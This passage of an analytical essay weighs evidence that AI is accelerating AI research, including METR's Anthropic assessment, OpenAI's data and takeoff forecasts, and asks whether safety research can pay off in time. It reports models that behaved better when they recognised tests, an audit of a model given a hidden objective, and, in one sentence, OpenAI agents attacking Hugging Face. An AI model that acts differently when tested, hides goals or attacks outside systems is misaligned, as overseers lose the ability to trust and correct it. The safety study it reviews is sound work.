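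Their conclusion that feedback is not yet strong enough depends on r being 1. If r were 1.9, at the top of Epoch AI's range, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the same 9% would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI's usefulness was rising, so the latest points were probably worth more than the early ones. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from newer measurements at Anthropic a labour uplift far larger than the speed-up in overall progress. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains hadn't reached the threshold by September, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

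### Whether, how fast, and starting when

"There will be an intelligence explosion" can mean that superintelligence eventually follows AGI, that it follows within a year, or that rapid progress begins on the day AGI arrives. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Superintelligence could follow AGI without a software explosion. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to produce still better AI. AI can also help design the chips. These loops take years because they require new factories and power stations. Anyone who doubts that takeoff will happen at all has to expect either a ceiling on AI ability not far above the human level or a political decision to stop.

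A takeoff of less than a year requires much stronger conditions. The initial jump must be large or r well above 1, compute must be a weak constraint, and the distance to superintelligence must be short. In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Those forecasts are old, and both groups have underestimated AI before, but they were asked about a much milder acceleration than a one-year takeoff.

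Faster AI research may also fail to produce superintelligence in the full sense. An AI company can test a change to a training program in minutes, but finding out whether a drug works or a policy was wise takes far longer. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow, easily checked abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They allow that a narrow system might discover something that spreads the gains to everything else, such as a way for models to learn quickly on the job.

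There is no strong reason to expect the fast period to start only after AGI. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies understand best. The Summit survey's definition of AGI includes the work of builders and barbers, so AGI in that sense could arrive when the fast period is well under way or even over. If the definition covered only cognitive work, AGI and the fast period would probably come closer together.

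Takeoff is also likely to be slower if AGI comes late. Forethought gives two reasons. First, if improvements are difficult and expensive, that would both delay AGI and slow progress after it. Second, the fastest feedback loop, software, is likely to be automated first, so a late AGI suggests that the software loop was not enough and that progress depends on the slower loops through chips.

The length of the gap between AGI and superintelligence matters to the theorist with the nine-year project mainly if AGI comes in the last few years before she finishes at the end of 2035. If AGI comes in 2028, her project is too late whether superintelligence takes six months or five years to follow. On the invented forecaster's probabilities, a one-year gap raises her chance of finishing in time from 40% to about 45%, and a three-year gap raises it to 57%. If the fast period came before AGI and the deadline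 fell a year before AGI, her chance would be about 37%.

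## Measuring whether AI already speeds up AI research

If the fast period can start before AGI, it may have started already. If it has, the records of AI companies should show some sign of it. The most detailed outside study of such records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the increase came from its own use of AI.

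### What METR saw

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the training methods had become, computing power and headcount figures, staff surveys, counts of code changes, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about fifteen key employees on a wide range of subjects, excluding the most sensitive ones. Anthropic declined a few requests for data.

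METR relied on the company's own scores for the unreleased models because it neither requested nor received access to them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR does have some independence from the companies it studies. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the group is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

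The unreleased models matter because a company's staff can work with a model for months before the public hears of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anyone tracking only public releases would have missed the most recent part of the trend.

### A doubled pace, with wide margins

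METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

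The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. The result also depends on how much harder the benchmark's hard tasks are assumed to be than its easy ones, because this assumption stretches or shrinks the distance between two high scores. Under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 times, which is hardly any, to 2.9 times. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

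METR also used other evidence to reach its overall judgement. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some disagreed, and the team would not have been surprised if the true speedup had been 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so compute growth can't explain the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If progress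 runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

METR also lists reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. In the other direction, some growth rates seem to have risen again very recently, and the index has at times understated how much more useful the models had become.

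### What the redactions leave uncheckable

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where they relied on removed material.

Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not much of the reasoning that leads from it to a forecast. METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration have been removed, along with its analysis of bottlenecks. METR reports that it saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more data, and it isn't confident in its current view. Forecasters most need to know what is causing the acceleration and whether a bottleneck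 is near. If AI is the cause, better AI should increase the pace further, but if a bottleneck is near, the pace will level off.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". His defence is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on one organisation's judgement of evidence that METR itself says had several plausible readings. The doubling therefore deserves as much weight as a well-informed expert opinion, but less than a measurement that others could repeat.

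### Anthropic's own threshold

Whether the number is above or below two matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In the version in force since July 2026, which Cotra quotes, models reach the threshold if overall progress is, or Anthropic expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI, not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

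In its public risk report of August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, though Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests could no longer register improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

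In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

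By early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. This is less certain than it looks, because METR compared the current rate with an average over nineteen months that may have been slow for Anthropic, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained earlier rate. If that fastest rate was 20% above METR's baseline, a doubling on METR's measure would be only a 1.67-fold increase on the policy's.

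### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. The day after it came out, she argued that AI can't double a company's overall progress without speeding up its researchers by much more than two. Her argument has three steps:

1. Training compute, one of the two factors in effective compute, kept growing at its old rate, so better methods must supply all of the extra speed. Suppose methods and compute used to contribute 10 units of progress a year each. Doubling the total from 20 to 40 while compute still gives 10 requires 30 from methods, three times as much as before. If compute used to contribute half as much as methods, the factor is 2.5. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's result.
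2. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. If experiment compute doesn't grow any faster either, output can rise 2 to 3 times only if labour rises by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so it takes a growing uplift merely to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she puts today's figure at about 10.

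She uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that each researcher thinks, reads, writes and talks at ten times the normal speed, as if fitting ten working days into one. This is a very demanding standard. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually fall short of it, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result varies widely with the starting figure. The next table applies the first two steps to the whole range that would not have surprised METR, assuming that compute previously contributed 50% to 100% as much as methods did.

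| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in finding better methods | Labour uplift this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4 to 6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The assumption of equal weights matters almost as much. If labour counted for two-thirds of research output instead of half, a threefold gain in methods would need only a 5.2-fold uplift. If compute were a severe bottleneck, no amount of labour would be enough. So if AI caused the acceleration in METR's result, that is also evidence that compute constrains research less than the strong version of the compute objection implies. Anyone convinced by that objection has some reason to suspect that the acceleration had another cause.

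Cotra notes that her figure fits what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered with an emoji and little thought, and because a gain in individual productivity isn't the same as a gain in the company's productivity.

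People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a METR experiment from spring 2025 in which sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge the effect. Researchers may also overestimate how much more they are getting done when they run more experiments. If they used to skip the ideas they thought least promising, the additional experiments are worth less than the old ones.

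Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in the spring, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Its author would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it was.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published more data about its own research than Anthropic has, and its results are less dramatic. In November it reported that agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March to 46%, with large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded in 35% of attempts to launch a training run and 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives success rates of 69%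 for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

OpenAI's use of AI agents for research has grown much faster than its results. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the agents' total daily work per researcher rose elevenfold, from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. Yet OpenAI's progress on its version of the ECI has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the whole field since late 2024.

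That 17% isn't directly comparable with METR's 1.9, because METR compared one company before and after a date, while OpenAI's figure is a single average that may include months before any acceleration. If OpenAI's models gained 14 points a year for the first eleven of roughly fourteen months, they would need to have gained about 25 a year in the last three to reach that average, or 1.8 times the earlier pace. The published average is consistent with such an acceleration but doesn't show that it happened.

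OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team that does equally well with 60% of its people has an uplift of at most 1.67 (1 ÷ 0.6). In Cotra's formula, a willingness to give up 30% of compute corresponds to an uplift of 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7), and both figures are far below 10 or 12.

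Some of that gap must come from differences in the questions. Staff may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, and some may have assumed they could fall back on older agents, in which case their answers measure only the newest agents' advantage over older ones. Anthropic's internal models may also be more useful than OpenAI's. But it's hard to believe that researchers at one leading company work twelve times faster with AI while those at another would give it up to keep less than half of their team. Asking people what they would give up for AI probably gets a more careful answer than asking for a multiple on Slack, and the answers are evidence against a tenfold uplift across AI companies in general.

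OpenAI's account of who has the ideas supports the same conclusion. Post-training and safety staff credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining staff said they had developed solutions together with Codex, the company's agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. In the company's earlier report, from September, agents rarely did high-level planning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, when staff were using agents more but also had more computing power, so the record can't be credited to either alone.

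OpenAI sees an acceleration in pretraining this year but attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless thinks AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI's view therefore differs considerably from METR's 80% for the past year, but not for the next one.

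### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

METR's assessment moved the AI Futures Project more than any other evidence. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of its forecasters, had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After converting METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending it:

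| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each additional ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
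| Keep only the runs of the project's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research-taste method is a simplified version of the project's own model. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace and estimates when AI would become good enough at choosing experiments. It gives two dates, one that allows for uncertainty in the inputs and one that doesn't. The method is conservative in one respect, because it leaves out any further acceleration, as do the extrapolations of self-reported uplift and of Anthropic's automation data.

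Each additional ECI point has recently brought more uplift than the last, and the ECI-based method extends that growth. If the staff's reports are accurate, it gives a date of December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the growth has been steeper and the date is July. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence within about a year, but it assumes a software-only explosion, so it isn't evidence that one will happen.

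For the last method, the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched METR's figure. Half of these runs reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, that date moved later, because the remaining runs accelerate less sharply.

February 2027 looks too early because, in the median surviving run, AI's research taste already equals that of a median researcher at the company in September 2026. OpenAI's staff don't rate their own agents that highly. Anthropic's models could have better research taste, but METR was told that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people.

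The filtering also raises a logical problem, because even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. Someone who fully trusted that figure would need evidence at least 24 times likelier if the speed-up were real than if it weren't (0.96 ÷ 0.04) to give it even odds. A judgement based on indirect evidence, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, is probably not that strong. Someone who trusted the model less could be persuaded by much weaker evidence, but would then have little reason to rely on the model's surviving runs for a date. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no firm conclusion.

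The simpler methods avoid that problem, but they are less independent than they look in a list of six. Most of them take Anthropic's recent acceleration as given, and two rely on what its staff say about their own productivity. If the speed-up from AI is really 1.3 times, most of the dates in the table move later.

All of these dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. OpenAI had already paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher is 60% likely in 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that year, her overall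 probability for 2027 is 42%.

### The sceptics' explanations

Anthropic's benchmark scores may have explanations other than AI speeding up its own development. One is that the company took a single large step. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in the spring, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that it might simply be a bigger model, trained with more compute than the trend would predict, after which progress would slow again. The article also suggested that Anthropic might tune its models to its internal benchmarks. METR's data are evidence against a single step, because the unreleased models that followed Mythos continued the faster trend and overall training compute had not started growing faster. Tuning to the benchmarks is harder for outsiders to rule out.

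Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up, since a company behind its rivals can progress quickly by adopting what they have already worked out. This agrees with METR's own warning about a slow start. But catching up ends when a company draws level, so it explains the past year better than it would another year at the same pace. Imas and Garicano's explanation is faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't fully rule this out, because staff and experiments cost money too.

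Naam's larger objection, the gap between benchmarks and real work, applies strongly to any forecast that AI will soon do research alone. It applies less to METR's estimate, because METR found that AI helps mainly as an assistant. An agent that fails at half of its longer tasks can still save a researcher a day if she can spot the failures quickly. That defence has limits, though, because OpenAI has found that work agents present as finished often contains mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

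Zvi, by contrast, found METR's conclusion unsurprising. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and company insiders had been warning for months. He reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi is right that the report agrees with what AI companies were already announcing, but most of those announcements come from Anthropic, so they are weaker evidence than they would be if OpenAI's figures showed the same doubling.

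The explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If AI causes most of the acceleration and better AI adds to it, Anthropic's pace should climb well above twice the old rate within months, and OpenAI's index should rise much faster than 16.4 points a year. If hiring, spending and catching up caused the acceleration, Anthropic's pace should fall back towards the old rate.

Even a constant speed-up would bring forward the expected date for someone who thinks AGI is ten to fifteen years away. Suppose that in October 2025 she expected AGI in October 2040 if progress continued at the same pace. If progress were twice as fast, AGI would arrive in spring 2033, and if it were 1.3 times as fast, in spring 2037. Both dates are too early if her forecast depended partly on abilities that benchmarks don't track and whose progress has not sped up.

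## Judging whether foundational safety research can pay off in time

If AGI may arrive in the early 2030s or sooner, a theorist needs to know how long a theory takes to become useful. The best guide is how long earlier ideas took, measured from first publication to first use in training or auditing a model that a company released.

### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them a score. A contractor watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one with the better behaviour. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices. If R1 and R2 are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, then

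P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R1 ÷ (e^R1 + e^R2)

The agent then learned to do whatever the reward model scored highly. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which would be hard to specify in code.

Researchers later used the method to train models to summarise text, and then to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 using rankings from about 40 contractors, who preferred the new model's answers to the original's 85% of the time. On 27 January 2022, four years and seven months after the first paper, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that the resulting InstructGPT models were now the default for developers using its service. Some customers had been using a beta version for more than a year, so the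 models were first used at most about three and a half years after that paper. OpenAI said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

The method spread partly because it improved the product with little extra training. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning one that makes a model noticeably more expensive or less capable.

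A theorist shouldn't expect the same speed, because the 2017 paper already described a working system, while a theory must first be turned into one. The starting date is also debatable. Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014, and cited experiments with human feedback from as early as 2009. Counting from 2009, the lag was about thirteen years.

The method still can't do what safety researchers most need, because it depends on people recognising good behaviour, which they may fail to do once a model's work is too advanced for them to judge. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were not directly addressing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported that the model was "far from fully aligned".

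### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, and much of it is basic science. In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues argued that researchers could divide an image-recognition network into "circuits", small groups of connected neurons that each have a function people can understand. One circuit combined detectors for wheels and windows into a detector for cars.

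Language models were harder to interpret because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In autumn 2023, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere made progress with sparse dictionaries, training a second network to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. They hoped that each entry would stand for one concept. By May 2024, Anthropic had applied the method, only as research, to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was already selling.

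Auditors began using these methods in 2025. That March, Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams, whose tools included sparse dictionaries, discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. In September, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company looked inside the model for signals that it recognised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed those signals, the model behaved somewhat worse, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Anthropic has run similar checks on models it released in 2026.

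So the lag was about five and a half years from the circuits work and two years from the first sparse dictionaries. The results are still limited. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that sparse autoencoders, the usual kind of sparse dictionary, gave negative results on practical tasks. The team then made them a lower priority. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, writes that if he gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 simple, randomly generated maths problems, nobody can predict from the model's internals how often it will solve them, so the only way to find out is to run it and count.

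### MIRI's agent foundations

Agent foundations has made less progress than interpretability despite having had more time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made it a main focus from 2013 and published a technical agenda in 2014. Its questions included how an agent should reason about mathematical facts that it hasn't had time to prove, and how to build an agent that doesn't resist correction. No AI company is known to have used a result from this work to train or audit a released model.

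Those twelve years included less work than their length suggests. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy line of research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the new research had "largely failed". MIRI had also kept a small agent foundations team going, but it did not try to enlarge that team in 2021 or 2022.

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and explained the change publicly in early 2024. Its first priority became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its second was communications to build support for such an agreement, and research would probably come third. MIRI gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The second was that politicians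 and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated both reasons. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier research. In a reply to a forum post by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote that it still did some alignment research, but "much less than before".

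MIRI made this decision because it had concluded that even about a decade was too short, not because its staff expected AGI unusually soon. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers estimated the number of years until AGI. The median was nine years (2032) and the mean was 14.6 (2038), which are close to the dates many safety researchers give now.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, went further and thought people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt the problem, but should first find ways to enhance human cognition. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed. She thought research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted more of it, especially empirical work that could support safety standards. In a comment on the strategy update, one reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach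 to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. The reader said that nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea about space, and that Einstein then made rapid progress without that idea.

That reply weakens the inference from MIRI's record to foundational research in general, because a dozen years of work by a handful of like-minded people is weak evidence of what a hundred people with different ideas could do. But the reply gives no reason to expect a researcher of Einstein's caliber by 2033.

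### Formal explanations of neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded and now leads again, wants to calculate a network's behaviour from its structure instead of from examples of how it behaves. This matters most for rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 10,000 test runs have a 99% chance of missing it. Tests could also miss a model that behaves well whenever an input looks like a test, no matter how many are run.

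One of ARC's researchers illustrates the difference with prime numbers. Suppose someone wants to know whether more numbers below 2^30 (about a billion) have an even or an odd number of prime factors. She scores each number +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, and wants the average score. She checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, a surplus of 40. The usual estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it divides 40 by 1,000 and gets 0.04. ARC's kind of estimate starts from an argument that the two cases should balance and treats the unchecked numbers as unrelated to the checked ones, so it divides 40 by 2^30 and gets about 0.00000004. This estimate could be badly wrong, but only if the argument misses some structure, which ARC hopes somebody can always find and add.

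ARC published the idea behind this work in 2022, and about a year ago it found a more precise version, the "matching sampling principle". This is the conjecture that, for any type of network with random weights, some estimate made without sampling will do at least as well as sampling. For simple layered networks, ARC has an algorithm that tracks summary statistics of the inputs layer by layer and beats sampling on average. ARC described its progress in 2025 as the fastest since 2022.

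However, random networks haven't learned anything. Training adds structure, and ARC doesn't yet know how to find that structure or use it in the estimate. Its researcher can't name one non-trivial problem of this type that ARC fully understands. ARC has spent little time on real-world data or on what behaviour the method should reward. It hasn't yet turned the last component, a way to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, into a precise conjecture. ARC also thinks it will have to watch a network throughout training, because cryptographers believe it's possible to scramble a finished program so that its code reveals only its behaviour.

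*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether anyone can find such explanations for real models. A reply compares the search to training a network. A sceptic could once have objected that a network has too few parameters to memorise that apples fall, pears fall and so on, and has no way to detect when to replace those facts with a general rule, but training produces networks that do this. The comparison is a reason to try, but training succeeded after people had found a good way to score the results, and ARC doesn't yet have an equivalent for explanations.

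### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is older. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe set it out in a 2009 textbook, and it describes models in which many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. For an idealised learner with *n* training examples, it scores each candidate solution approximately by

n × loss + λ × ln(n)

where the loss is the average error per example and λ measures the solution's complexity. The learner favours the solution with the lowest total. Suppose a crude rule has a loss of 0.110 and a λ of 10, while a more refined one has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50. The learner will prefer the crude rule up to about 43,000 examples and the refined one after that. So the theory can predict sudden changes during training, and it might one day indicate which data would lead a model to learn an honest rule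 instead of a deceptive one.

Timaeus, a nonprofit that began in October 2023 to apply the theory to AI safety, was initially unsure whether the theory would be useful for real networks. After its first full year, it reported that its papers had confirmed several key predictions and that its techniques worked on models with billions of parameters. In 2026 its staff joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found a larger organisation, Resolution, which also covers other branches of theory. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports initial funding of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy.

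Resolution thinks that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how anyone trains frontier models, and that doing so in two or three years would be immensely hard. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, expects full superintelligence in roughly that period, according to Reed's introduction to an interview with him. Resolution also thinks singular learning theory may show which parts of training influence a model's behaviour, but would need help from other theories to show what that behaviour should be.

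### The lags beside three AGI dates

| Line of work | First published | First use on a released model | Lag | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | Default on OpenAI's service, January 2022 | 4.6 years | Reliable feedback on work people can't judge |
| Interpretability, counted from circuits | March 2020 | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 5.5 years | Predictions of behaviour from a model's internals |
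| Sparse dictionaries alone | Autumn 2023 | The same audit | 2 years | Consistent gains on practical tasks |
| Agent foundations | 2014 | None known | 12 years so far | A method that works on a real model |
| ARC's formal explanations | 2022 | None known | 4 years so far | Trained networks and real data |
| Singular learning theory in AI safety | October 2023 (the theory itself, 2009) | None known | 3 years so far | Any effect on how companies train frontier models |

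Suppose a researcher publishes a new idea in January 2027, and AGI arrives at the end of 2028, 2033 or 2038. The last column is based on the invented forecaster whose median year is 2033.

| Lag | In use by | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2033 | AGI in 2038 | Chance of use before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | January 2029 | Just too late | 5 years to spare | 10 years to spare | 90% |
| 4.6 years | August 2031 | Too late | 2.4 years to spare | 7.4 years to spare | 69% |
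| 5.5 years | Mid-2032 | Too late | 1.5 years to spare | 6.5 years to spare | 61% |
| 12 years or more | 2039 or later | Too late | Too late | Too late | 33% at most |

If AGI arrives in 2028, a new idea will be too late even if it develops as quickly as sparse dictionaries did. If AGI arrives in 2033, a new idea has to develop about as fast as the successful cases did. If AGI arrives in 2038, there is time for one serious setback.

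Existing programmes have a head start. If they progressed at the same pace as interpretability, ARC's work would come into use in about 2028 and singular learning theory in spring 2029. The date for ARC looks optimistic, since it hasn't yet applied its method to the kind of network that companies sell.

Companies may also use an idea for years before it makes anyone safe. They have trained models on human preferences for nearly five years, and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

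### Forgotten failures and unused theories

All the completed lags in the table come from ideas that worked. Suppose ten research programmes start in the same year, three come into use after five years, and the other seven never do. Someone who later studies the methods in use will conclude that theory takes five years to come into use, but a funder choosing among the ten at the start had a 30% chance of picking one that ever would. If an idea has that 30% chance of working, and a 69% chance of arriving before AGI if it works, its overall chance of arriving in time is about 21%.

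The true proportion is unknown because nobody keeps a list of abandoned safety ideas. None of the three theoretical programmes in the table has yet been applied to a released model, but two are younger than interpretability was at its first audit.

Even a finished theory may go unused. About a decade ago, a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, showed that mathematical verification could make software much more secure. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), power grids, water systems and air traffic control are still vulnerable where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet. Verification has been slow and expensive, so few organisations have paid for it.

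In early 2024, ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, started work through its Safeguarded AI programme to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's output against a formal description of what is safe. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. Even if the gatekeeper works perfectly, the most dangerous systems could therefore go unchecked because their developers hadn't agreed to use it.

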